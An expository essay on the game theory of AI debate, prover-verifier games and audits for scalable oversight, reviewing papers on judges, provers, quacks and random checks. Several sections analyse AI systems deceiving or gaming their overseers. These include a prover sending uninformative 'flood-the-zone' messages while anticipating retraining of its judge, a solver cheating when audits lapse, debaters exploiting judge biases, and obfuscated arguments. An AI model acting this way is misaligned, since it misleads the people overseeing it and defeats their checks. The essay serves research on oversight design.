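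That argument depends on the prover responding to a sound judge with correct proofs, and the logarithm doesn't quite guarantee this. A sound judge gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, so the prover's loss on those problems is infinite. Its average loss is then infinite too, whatever it does on the other problems, so a prover choosing one policy for all problems has no reason to prefer proofs to nonsense. It does have a reason if it sees the problem before choosing, as in the second row, or if the judge always gives each answer at least a little probability.

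When both players choose at once, a sound and complete protocol is still an equilibrium, by the same reasoning. But babbling is also an equilibrium, and neither player can switch from babbling to a protocol without the other.

A prover who leads not only fails to coordinate with the judge but also has a reason to keep the judge ignorant. Anil and colleagues prove this with a small example. The answer is yes or no with equal probability, and the prover can either reveal it or always send the same blank message. If the prover reveals it, the judge learns to read the messages and gives "yes" no probability when the answer is no, so the prover, which is rewarded for a "yes", has infinite loss. If the prover sends blanks, the judge can only guess 50–50, and the prover's loss is only log 2. They call the blank-message strategy "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of publishing so much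 material that nobody can tell what is true.

This result depends on the shape of the loss. A well-calibrated judge's probability of "yes" averages one half whatever the judge learns, and under a logarithmic loss the prover loses more from low probabilities than it gains from high ones. A prover who cared only about the average probability of "yes" would be indifferent between sending proofs and sending noise.

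Anil and colleagues also analysed gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, on a version of this example. If the prover improves its messages while treating the judge's policy as given, the pair converge on informative messages. If the prover takes into account how the judge will respond, they converge on noise. The judge adapts fully to the prover in both analyses, so the difference comes from whether the prover anticipates that adaptation. A system that can foresee how developers will retrain its judge might therefore have a reason to send uninformative messages.

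### Attacking a frozen judge

Working out how a follower will respond to every change in the leader's policy takes a lot of computation, so in their simulations Anil and colleagues trained both players without giving either the lead. They then tested whether the judge would have done well as a leader. They froze it and attacked it in two ways, by continuing to train the prover against it and by using a powerful optimiser to adjust the messages directly until the judge accepted. High accuracy during training would not have shown this, because the judge might only have learned to spot a quirk of the prover it trained with.

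In one task, the prover saw a single bit and could send any of 16 symbols. In another, it saw a 10-by-10 image containing a small plus sign in one of two colours. The judge, which could examine only part of the image, had to name the colour, and the prover's messages told it where to look. When no plus of the right colour existed, the prover learned to send the location of the most similar-looking patch, and the judge learned to reject it.

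The frozen judge accepted every true claim in both tasks. It also rejected every false claim in the first task, and in the second it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A judge trained with a prover who always argued for the correct answer scored 0 on false claims, which means that it accepted all of them. (The results label these scores "precision", but a judge who accepts every true claim can't have a precision of 0. They make sense as the share of false claims rejected.)

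For the image task, Anil and colleagues reported the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the frozen judge did best against the attacks. The 0.99 result therefore shows that training can find a robust judge, but not that it usually does. The attacks may also have missed false proofs that the judge would accept.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, proved a similar theorem for language models solving school mathematics problems. Their prover is assigned either a helpful role, in which it should convince the judge with a correct solution, or a "sneaky" role, in which it should convince the judge with an incorrect one. The theorem assumes that any solution that fits the prover's role earns more reward than any that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, more convincing ones earn more. Under these conditions,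 when the judge commits first, equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. If some wrong solution could fool the judge, the sneaky prover would use it, so the judge would have chosen a different policy.

This version avoids the infinite losses, but the proof still assumes that one of the available judges is perfect. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) makes the same assumption when it extends the theorem to a game in which a separate model rewrites a solver's possibly wrong answer for the judge. If no available rule can tell right answers from wrong ones, commitment still secures the best available rule, but that rule may not be good.

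Kirchner and colleagues' training only loosely matches the theorem. In each round they first trained the judge on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against that judge, so the judge responded to past provers instead of anticipating the next one. Even so, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the judges from later rounds. People given 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work, although that prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

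### Judges who randomise, and several provers

Anil and colleagues' theorem covers judges who never accept a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this is a severe restriction. Such a judge can settle only problems in NP, however many questions it asks, while a judge who asks random questions and tolerates occasional errors can settle those in PSPACE. Random questions help because the prover can't prepare for them. For example, to test whether two networks have the same structure, a judge can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

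Once errors are allowed, committing first no longer guarantees that the judge chooses a good protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day construct a game in which a good protocol exists but a judge who commits first doesn't choose it. The judge minimises its average loss, so if one problem is common enough, it accepts mistakes on rarer ones to get that one right. They fix this by scoring the judge on its worst cases, adding its highest error rate on true claims to its highest error rate on false ones. With these losses, a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of the game in which the judge commits first.

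"Valid" is a weak standard here, since the two error rates only have to add up to less than 1. A judge that accepts every true claim and five-eighths of false ones would qualify. If the judge draws new random questions for each test, it can run ten tests and accept only claims that pass all of them, which lets through less than 1% of false ones. Repeating the test doesn't help a judge that doesn't randomise, because it would give the same verdict all ten times.

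The result extends to two provers who share the same goal. They may agree on a plan and a source of random numbers beforehand but can't talk to each other while the judge questions them. A protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium in which the judge leads and the provers coordinate their replies. In theory, cross-examination makes the judge powerful enough to settle every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are far too long for the judge to read. The judge catches these provers through inconsistencies between their stories, since they are allies and, unlike debaters, have no reason to expose each other.

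Hammond and Adam-Day tried several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o played the provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the judge. Their one-prover and two-prover protocols improved accuracy by about 11% over a judge trained alone. Some of that gap came from the training method, because a modified version of it made the lone judge much more accurate. They also didn't use the algorithms they describe for making the judge a leader, so the experiment tests the value of questioning more than that of committing first.

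### Random audits

A judge can commit to a rule without committing to a verdict. For example, a judge who can't check everything can commit to checking at random. This audit policy is a chance node that the judge has chosen.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, show what happens without commitment. A "solver" model can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to spend resources checking it. If the solver were always honest, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would then cheat. In the only equilibrium, both randomise. Suppose cheating adds 1 to the solver's payoff whether or not it is caught, and getting caught subtracts 4. For the auditor, each catch adds 1 and each audit subtracts 0.2. The auditor then checks 25% of answers and the solver cheats on 20%. A harsher penalty would reduce the number of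 audits but not the amount of cheating, because the solver's cheating rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

An auditor who committed to checking 26% of answers would eliminate cheating with almost no extra checking, but it would then never catch anyone and would have an incentive to stop checking. An auditor who cared only about its own reward would do better to announce 24%, since the solver would then cheat every time and give it many cheats to catch. Agarwal and colleagues have a separate program adjust both models' rewards during training, so their method doesn't depend on the auditor keeping its commitment. This in effect makes the person who designs the rewards the leader, with the solver and the auditor as followers.

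Bańka and Chudziak (2026) tested a preset audit rate with two GPT-4.1 agents in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*. A trader proposed a financial position and attached up to four checkable claims, such as that its risk was within the limit. A risk manager audited proposals at random and otherwise followed set rules, including a rule to reject most borderline proposals without claims. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches V/(V + L), where V is the trader's gain from getting a forbidden position approved and L is the loss if caught. This assumes that honest and dishonest claims take the same effort to write.

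With an audit rate of 0.3, the chance of detection is at most 0.3. Deterrence would have required a chance of 0.33 in the main setting, where V was 1 and L was 2, and 0.67 when Bańka and Chudziak made cheating more attractive by setting V to 2 and L to 1. Forbidden positions nevertheless made up only 0.2% of approvals in the first case and 0.4% in the second. They credit the threat of audits, but by their own formula cheating had a positive expected payoff in both settings. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% in the main setting without any audits. A likelier explanation is that the trader was a prompted model that hadn't been trained to maximise its payoff, so it wasn't optimising against the audit policy.

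The study gives better evidence for checkable claims. Borderline proposals that complied with the rules were approved more than 96% of the time when they included such claims, and at most about 9% of the time when they didn't.

A judge that audits at random should announce the probability of an audit but not which items it has drawn. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes a random schedule that the auditor discloses in full, and notes that the randomness then creates no surprise. The audit also has to reveal the truth. Bańka and Chudziak assume that it does, but checks in difficult debates are usually noisy, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), which derives the best audit policies for several settings, leaves noisy checks as an open problem.

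### Can a human judge commit?

A frozen AI judge is literally committed, because it can't change during training. It is committed to its actual behaviour, which may differ from the instructions in its prompt. A human judge may have a clear rule but remains free to break it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the AI judge must mark a mathematical solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. The judge will sometimes have to reject a correct solution despite being fairly sure it is right, but the rule also removes the benefit of citing theorems that don't exist. A person who cares about getting each case right will want to make exceptions, and debaters who expect exceptions will keep citing results without proving them. The instructions also let the judge decide which results count as advanced, so even a judge that follows them faithfully has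 not fully committed to a rule in advance.

A written rubric can make the judge's commitment more credible if it is specific enough for someone else to check whether the judge followed it. An organisation can then pay judges for applying the rubric, have a second person review a sample of verdicts, or choose at random which claims to audit. Publishing the rubric also lets debaters respond to it without having to infer it from verdicts.

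Announcing a rule can help even when the rule is arbitrary. In the main example of *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, a politician asks two economists, one for and one against raising the minimum wage, to give four historical examples each. One side has 32 examples and the other has 8, but both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the examples alone which side has more. The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, which the economist with more examples is more likely to be able to satisfy. For a finer rule, the politician could rank every possible set of four examples at random, publish the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The stronger side has 35,960 sets to choose from and the weaker side has 70, so the economist with fewer examples would win only about 0.2% of the time.

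The model assumes that the politician can commit to any rule, but this one would be easy to follow. Once both economists are submitting their highest-ranked sets, the higher-ranked set probably comes from the side with more evidence, so a politician who wants to be right has no reason to depart from the rule. The power to commit adds nothing when the judge would want to follow the best rule anyway, but announcing the rule is still useful because it tells the economists which ranking to use.

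## Why a judge who chooses can make truth-telling stable

When two speakers look equally credible, a judge who wants to be right can pick either one without lowering the chance of being right. In the speech-or-check example, this freedom sustained a bad equilibrium, because the judge could keep a bias that never affected a verdict. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* analyses a game in which the same freedom is useful. The judge breaks ties in a way that looks like a bias, and this sustains an equilibrium in which the better-informed speaker tells the truth.

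### An expert, a quack and a judge

The right answer is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. One speaker, the expert, knows the answer, while the other, the quack, knows nothing about it. The speakers know which is which, but the judge thinks each is equally likely to be the expert. The judge also has a private signal that differs from the right answer by a random error, which is equally likely to take any value between −n and n. A smaller n therefore means a better-informed judge.

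Both speakers send the judge a number at the same time. The judge compares the numbers with its signal and has to pick one speaker. It earns 1 for picking the expert and 0 for picking the quack, and a speaker earns 1 if the judge picks it. Economists call such messages cheap talk because sending a number doesn't directly affect a speaker's payoff, and no evidence comes with it.

A message "fits" if it lies within n of the judge's signal. The true answer always fits, so if the expert is honest and only one message fits, the judge knows who the expert is. The hard cases are ties, where both messages fit.

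In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, the players behave as follows:

- The expert reports the true answer.
- The quack draws a number at random from the same distribution as the true answers.
- The judge picks the speaker whose message fits and, in a tie, tends to favour the number further from 0.

The judge loses no accuracy by favouring the more extreme number. If the two messages are 0.2 and 0.9 and both fit, the expert is as likely to have sent 0.2 as 0.9, because the quack copies the distribution of true answers. The judge will therefore be right half the time whichever it picks.

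A number near the middle of the range is more likely to fit the judge's signal than one near the edge, so if the judge tossed a coin in every tie, the quack would stick to moderate numbers. Economists call this pandering, which means shifting a message towards what the listener already finds plausible. The judge's tilt towards extreme numbers offsets the advantage of moderate ones, so the quack has no reason to prefer them.

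Many tie-breaking rules achieve this balance. In one, the judge's probability of picking the more extreme message depends only on that message's distance from 0. It rises from 1/2 at 0 to 1 − n/3 at either end of the range.

### The numbers when n is 1/2

The table below compares a fixed judge who tosses a coin in ties with the judge in the truthful equilibrium. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas for n = 1/2, in which case a message m from the quack fits with probability 1/2 − m²/4.

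| Quack's message | Chance it fits | Quack wins, coin toss | Judge picks it if it fits, equilibrium | Quack wins, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.208 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.83 | 0.208 |

Against the coin-tossing judge, the quack's best message is 0, which wins with probability 0.25. The expert still tells the truth, because a true answer always fits and no other message does better. These two policies are an equilibrium between the speakers, and the judge is right 75% of the time.

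A judge who is a player would stop tossing a coin. An honest expert almost never says exactly 0, so a speaker who does is almost certainly the quack. The judge could pick the other speaker and almost always be right, so the coin toss is not a best response and the three policies are not an equilibrium.

In the truthful equilibrium, the quack wins with probability ½(n − n²/3) = 5/24, or about 0.208. Two separate calculations confirm this. A random message, averaged over the whole range, fits with probability 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, and the judge picks it in half of those cases, which gives 5/24. A message of exactly 1 fits only a quarter of the time, but the judge then picks it with probability 1 − n/3 = 5/6, so the quack wins with probability 1/4 × 5/6 = 5/24.

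The judge's accuracy is therefore about 79% instead of 75%. For n up to 1/2, the difference is n²/6, so it is close to zero for a well-informed judge. The content of the wrong answers changes more than their frequency. The quack gives the coin-tossing judge the same safe answer every time, while in the truthful equilibrium the quack's answers are as varied as the true ones.

### Why the expert doesn't exaggerate

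When the answer is 0 and n is still 1/2, an expert who says 0 wins with probability about 0.708, even if the judge favours extreme numbers. Such a judge might seem to give the expert a reason to say 0.5 instead, but the quack's message fails to fit half the time, and an honest expert wins all of those cases. In ties, an expert who says 0 has the same odds as a quack who says 0, which adds the other 0.208.

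The expert can't win outright more often by saying 0.5, because whether the quack's message fits depends on the truth, not on what the expert says. But the expert's message would fit only half the time, so the expert would tie less often. Even if the judge picked the expert whenever neither message fitted, the expert's chance of winning would fall to about 0.64. A claim of 1 would never fit.

The same reasoning applies to any true answer. A lie can only shrink the range of signals that both messages fit. The quack's indifference also means that no message can win more than 0.208 from ties. The expert therefore can't gain by lying, whatever the judge would do after two messages that don't fit.

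But too strong a tilt toward extreme messages would lead even an expert who knew the answer to exaggerate. Suppose the judge always picked the more extreme message in a tie and tossed a coin if neither message fitted. When the truth was 0, an honest expert would lose every tie and win half the time overall. If it said 0.5 instead, it would win about 56% of the time.

### Rewarding belief instead of a verdict

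Older work on experts who want to look competent reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies a single expert of unknown ability who receives an imperfect signal and makes a report. The expert's payoff depends on what an evaluator believes about the expert's ability after learning the truth and comparing it with the report.

The simplest example has two states of the world, high and low. Suppose an average expert's signal is right 70% of the time. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium only if everyone's initial probability for "high" is between 30% and 70%. If it is 80%, an expert who receives a "low" signal still thinks "high" is about 63% likely, and so reports "high" to have the best chance of looking right. In equilibrium, the reports then contain no information.

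With a continuous range of signals, the problem is more general. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that fully honest reporting is impossible for almost any choice of initial beliefs and payoffs. In their main examples, the expert wants to shade an honest report towards what the evaluator expected beforehand. Some information can still get through. In the related model in *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), the expert can credibly convey the direction of its information but not the strength, and sends at most two distinct messages in equilibrium.

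*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* attributes the difference mainly to what the judge does with its belief. A judge whose belief sets the rewards must reward two speakers equally if it considers them equally credible. This has the same effect as tossing a coin, and the quack returns to moderate answers. A judge who must choose a winner can hold the same even belief and still favour one speaker. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that competition between experts changed nothing in their model, but they noted that their assumptions rule out giving the whole reward to the expert with the best reputation, which is how a debate rewards its speakers.

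The two models also differ in other ways. Ottaviani and Sørensen found honesty to be stable in rare cases, including when an expert's signal is either exactly right or pure noise. That case resembles the choice between a perfect expert and an ignorant quack, so perfect knowledge could explain some of the honesty. But *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* extends the result to an expert with imperfect information, as long as the quack knows only a blurred version of what the expert knows. The proof no longer works if both speakers have independent information about the truth. Two copies of the same AI model that have reasoned separately about a question may be closer to that case.

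The paper's main application is to people who compare two chatbots' answers for training, where one chatbot has access to the source it needs and the other can only produce something plausible. Pandering in this setting is sycophancy, or telling users what they already believe. The model gives developers a reason to be careful about replacing a judge's verdict with the judge's stated confidence. A confidence score may look like a more informative reward, but it leaves the judge no way to offset the advantage of safe answers.

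### Why commitment and longer debates add nothing

In the truthful equilibrium, the judge does as well without committing to a rule as it could by announcing one in advance. This is because, if we take the expert's honesty as given, the judge and the quack are playing a zero-sum game, and a player who can randomise gains nothing by committing first in such a game.

The proof also covers every other way of organising the conversation. Whatever questions the judge asks, and however many rounds it allows, the quack can always claim to be the expert and make up an answer. Against any rule, some way of making up answers wins at least as often as the quack does in the truthful equilibrium. So with n at 1/2, no procedure can make the judge right more than about 79% of the time in equilibrium.

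Longer debates may even do harm. If the speakers take turns publicly and n is below 1/4, the judge does worse in every truthful equilibrium than when they report simultaneously. A quack who speaks second has already heard the right answer and can tailor its own number to it.

This is consistent with Irving and colleagues' case for debate. They expect extra rounds to help by leading to a statement that the judge can check. In the expert-and-quack game, the judge can check claims only against its signal, however long the debate runs, so more talk adds no evidence.

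### How much depends on the assumptions

The judge does no better by committing to a rule than in the best equilibrium, but the game also has worse equilibria. In a babbling equilibrium, the judge is right half the time. In another, the expert reports only whether the answer is positive or negative, and the quack guesses. If only one speaker's sign matches the judge's signal, the judge picks that speaker, and otherwise it picks at random. When n is 1/2, this judge is right about 69% of the time, as calculated from the model's assumptions. In either equilibrium, the judge might do better by announcing the tie-breaking rule from the truthful equilibrium.

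The truthful equilibrium requires the judge to favour extreme answers by the right amount when it breaks ties, but nothing in the judge's own payoff would lead it to that rule. The judge is indifferent in every tie, so it gets no direct feedback on how it breaks them. If it drifted towards tossing coins, its accuracy would stay the same until the quack changed its behaviour.

It also requires the judge to understand how each speaker behaves and to draw the correct inference from every pair of messages. Real listeners may not manage this. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* cites an experiment by Alysandratos and colleagues (2023) in which many people who compared an expert's advice with a populist's failed to identify the expert.

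Another strong assumption is that exactly one of the two speakers is an expert. This makes the judge's problem purely comparative, because evidence against one speaker is equally strong evidence for the other. In AI debate, the two debaters are often copies of one model, and both may know the answer or neither may. If the judge instead chooses between a single speaker and a fixed alternative, the expert can still be honest, but the quack sometimes overuses extreme claims, because an extreme claim that fits is stronger evidence of expertise.

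The quack's behaviour is less robust than the expert's even with two speakers. Suppose the judge starts 60% confident that one speaker is the expert, and n is 1/2. If that speaker is actually the quack, it keeps its answers between −2/3 and 2/3, whereas a quack with the weaker reputation still uses the whole range. The expert remains honest in both cases. A system that users already trust would therefore give less extreme wrong answers than one they distrust. Researchers could test this by changing the name attached to a chatbot's answers.

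The speakers also know each other's type. This assumption seems demanding for AI systems, since a model that invents an answer may not know that it is the quack. The judge can't refuse to choose. If it could abstain and commit to a rule, it could identify the expert every time. For example, it could announce that it will pick nobody unless both speakers name the same one as the expert. The quack would then lose no matter what it said, so it would gain nothing by lying. Without commitment the threat is weak, because a judge who hears conflicting claims would rather guess than pick nobody.

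### Older models of competing advocates

A separate line of research gives the speakers hard evidence, which they can withhold but not fake. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked whether competition between such speakers brings out everything relevant, and found that it depends on the listener. A sophisticated listener, who knows what the speakers might be hiding and what they want, may need only one speaker. This listener can treat silence as a sign of bad news, so the speaker has a reason to reveal anything better than the listener would otherwise assume.

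A naive or poorly informed listener can't do this, and competition between speakers doesn't generally make up for it. But if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition means the listener needs less sophistication and prior knowledge, because each side wants to show what the other would like to hide. According to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the condition for full revelation is that at least one speaker must want the truth known, whatever it is. A fixed judge who simply believes the facts it has seen can then be good enough. The expert-and-quack game lacks this protection because the quack can say any number it likes.

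Even with hard evidence, adding a second speaker can hurt the listener. In earlier work, including that of Milgrom and Roberts, the informed speakers generally all know the same things. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models speakers who each have separate information and a cost of presenting it. A speaker who stays silent to save that cost may leave the listener with too low an opinion of its case. If it expects another speaker's evidence to bring that opinion closer to the truth, it has less to lose by staying silent, so it presents less. This happens even when the two speakers want opposite verdicts, and the listener can end up worse off than with one speaker. The listener reasons perfectly, so the loss comes entirely from how the speakers respond to each other.

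*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) comes closest to comparing the two models of the judge directly. A listener must choose between two outcomes on the basis of five facts, each of which supports one outcome, and the right outcome is the one most facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but there is time for only two arguments. At first, the listener's rule for deciding who wins is a fixed part of the design.

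The best rule gives the wrong outcome in 4 of the 32 possible cases if one debater presents both arguments, in 5 if the debaters present one argument each at the same time, and in 3 if one debater replies to the other. The best rule for replies looks arbitrary. For example, only fact 2 counts as a successful reply to fact 1, although all five facts matter equally. Like the judge's taste for extreme answers, this apparent bias has a use. It makes omissions informative, because a debater who answers fact 1 with fact 3 in effect admits that fact 2 supports the other side.

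Glazer and Rubinstein then make the listener a player who wants to choose correctly. The best rule is still an equilibrium. When the second debater answers fact 1 with fact 2, the listener puts the probability that the first debater is right at 0.2, and when the answer is fact 3, at 0.75, so following the rule is in the listener's interest. In another equilibrium, which they call "particularly natural", each debater presents facts in numerical order and the listener assumes that any skipped fact supports the other side. This equilibrium gives the wrong outcome in 7 cases, more than twice as many as the best rule. A listener who chooses can therefore match the best fixed rule without committing to it, but could also end up in the worse equilibrium.

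## How debaters exploit a fixed judge

A debater facing a fixed judge only needs to learn what wins, because the judge doesn't adapt to its strategy. Training therefore rewards debaters for exploiting any systematic error in the judge's verdicts, and each debater's best response fully exploits those errors. The damage depends largely on whether both sides can exploit the same errors equally well.

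### A model of evidence and style

Suppose debaters A and B each present a case with some amount of evidence, E, and some amount of style, S. Style covers anything that sways the judge without bearing on the answer, such as length or a confident tone. The judge follows the rule

log(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = w(E_A − E_B) + v(S_A − S_B),

where w is the weight the judge gives to evidence and v the weight it gives to style. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a verdict for A. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%. An unbiased judge would have v = 0.

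Each debater does best by making its own total, wE + vS, as large as possible, whatever the opponent does. If style costs nothing and both debaters can raise it to the same maximum, both will. The two style terms then cancel, leaving only the difference in evidence. For example, let w = 1 and v = 2, let style range from 0 to 1, and give the honest debater one more unit of evidence than the liar:

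| Honest debater's style | Liar's style | Log-odds | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

The judge in the last row is as biased as ever, but the bias no longer affects who wins.

This result assumes that style doesn't displace evidence. If each debater has a fixed number of words and a word of style moves the judge more than a word of evidence, both will use every word for style. Their style still cancels out, but the judge has no evidence to go on, so each side is equally likely to win. The speech-or-check example had a milder version of this problem, because both debaters made long speeches and the judge never saw a check.

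### Where style fails to cancel

Some biases favour a speaking position. Suppose the judge adds 2 to the log-odds of whoever speaks last. In the example above, the honest debater then wins 95% of the time when speaking last and 27% when speaking first. Randomising the order makes the contest fair, but the honest debater's average win rate falls from 73% to 61%. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this effect, because a debate is probably far from truth-promoting if reversing the order of the arguments changes the payoffs a lot.

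A bias towards a particular answer is harder to remove, because it favours that answer whichever position its debater speaks in. If the judge starts out leaning towards the false answer by 2, the honest debater wins only 27% of debates in either position.

Lies may also be easier to make appealing, because a liar can choose whichever falsehood sounds best, while an honest debater has to work with the facts. If the liar can reach a style of 1.5 and the honest debater only 1, the difference cancels the honest debater's advantage in evidence, and each wins half the time. In general, the liar wins more than half the time when v times its lead in style is greater than w times its deficit in evidence.

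Unequal skill has a similar effect. Using two copies of the same AI should reduce the skill gap, although the copies may still differ in how well they play each role. Kovařík and Carey also expect a losing debater to deliberately complicate the debate, as human players sometimes do in the board game Go. In the model, confusing the judge lowers w, the weight on evidence. If w falls from 1 to 0.2, the honest debater's chance of winning drops from 73% to 55%, even when the debaters are equal in style.

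Finally, the judge can be wrong about the evidence. A weak argument may look strong to a judge who misreads a statistic or holds a false belief about chemistry, and the honest debater may have no correction that this judge can follow. Because debaters choose their arguments, a judge who is usually right may still be easy to fool. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of misreading any given claim, independent of the others, and a liar has 200 claims to choose from and knows which ones the judge will misread. The chance that at least one will fool the judge is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

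### When there is more to say than time allows

Even a judge who reads every argument correctly can take in only a limited number of them. Feature debate, Kovařík and Carey's toy model, sets this limit at N rounds, with each debater revealing one fact per round. A debater's payoff depends on how close its answer is to the judge's final belief, compared with the opponent's answer.

If the right answer depends on at most N facts, every equilibrium gives the right answer, because either debater alone can reveal all the relevant facts. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the worst-case error is as large as possible.

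Suppose a contract is valid only if it meets five conditions, each with an independent 50% chance of being met, and the debate lasts two rounds. The contract meets all five, so the correct probability that it is valid is 1. The judge initially puts that probability at 1/32. The debater arguing for validity reveals two met conditions, which raises the judge's estimate to 1/8, while the opponent spends both turns on irrelevant facts. Because the judge ends at 1/8, a debater who answers 1/8 beats one who answers 1, so both debaters should give the wrong answer.

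This failure depends on Kovařík and Carey's assumption that the judge updates as if nobody had selected the facts strategically. If the contract had failed any condition, the opponent could have settled the debate by revealing that failure. A judge who took this into account would conclude from the opponent's irrelevant facts that the contract was valid, however many conditions there were.

That judge would also fail on other questions, such as whether the number of met conditions is odd. If each condition is as likely to be met as not, the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the debaters have revealed all five, so no single fact favours either side and the judge learns nothing from a debater's silence. If conditions are rarely met, the judge will be confident after every argument but will change sides each time a debater reveals another met condition.

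A dishonest debater can also stall with objections that take one round to raise but three to answer. In a ten-round debate about a question that depends on four facts, three such objections take nine rounds to answer and leave the honest debater only one for the original case. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because the answer to the question also depends on the facts that would settle each objection.

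Debate works better when some facts matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey show that if each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before it, the error shrinks quickly as rounds are added, long before the judge has heard every fact.

### Flaws that nobody can find

A debate can save time by following a single disputed claim instead of examining the whole argument. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, the opponent challenges one of them, and they repeat the process until the judge can check what remains. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem with this approach, based on experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know there is a flaw but neither can find it.

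For example, a debater can falsely claim that a large number is prime. Fast tests can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be infeasible to find. The liar can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. If each step has ten claims and one is false, the opponent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the false claim five times in a row. Otherwise the judge checks a small range, correctly finds no factor in it, and rewards the liar. A more accurate judge would not help, because the judge's check was already correct.

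One solution is to require more complete arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which debaters must write out their reasoning in a form that people could check in full, though a human judge needs to look at only a few steps. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version humans can check may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

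*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes the need to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. They break that claim down the same way, and a human judges the final one. Alice's reward for predicting the direction of Bob's errors is proportional to their size.

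Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1. Her expected gain is zero, so she can no longer profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

The protocol's guarantees rest on two main assumptions about honest arguments:

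- **Provability:** Alice can correctly answer every smaller question that her argument raises.
- **Stability:** Small errors in the smaller claims rarely overturn the conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the conclusion would take flaws in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one flawed study is enough, and ρ is 50. In a mathematical proof where every step has to hold, ρ equals the number of steps.

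Bob can beat a dishonest prover even if these assumptions fail, but an honest prover whose only arguments are unstable may lose too. The protocol would be safe on such questions but not useful. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, using computation that grows exponentially with the number of claims per step. It doesn't provide a working training method, because the procedure that constructs Bob needs the true answers. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the researchers corrected it in the 2026 version.

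*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable problems more simply. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or he can challenge one of her claims, chosen at random with probabilities calculated from how the claims combine. In the drug example with two-thirds support, a random challenge to a supporting study has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false conclusion. Over three levels, Bob would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to catch a lie, even though a full tree with 99 claims at each step would contain 970,299 final claims.

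The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. A substantially better protocol would have to rely on some assumption about how people reach their judgements.

### When people are wrong in predictable ways

These protocols all end with a human answering a small question, and they reward the truth only if that answer is good enough. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made this an explicit requirement in its sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The sketch covers an AI system trained by debate that does research inside an AI company. It requires "good human input", meaning that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people will be asked.

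A model trained to imitate people would do most of the judging, so both people's systematic error and the model's systematic error in imitating them have to be limited.

Random errors matter less than consistent ones. If a judge picks the wrong side in a random 10% of debates, telling the truth still wins 90% of the time on every question, and training can average out the noise. But if the judge always picks the wrong side on a particular 10% of questions, training will teach debaters to lie on those questions.

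Researchers can test human judges in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to fields where the answers are unknown. UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest requirements to meet and says the overall argument is not yet strong with current techniques.

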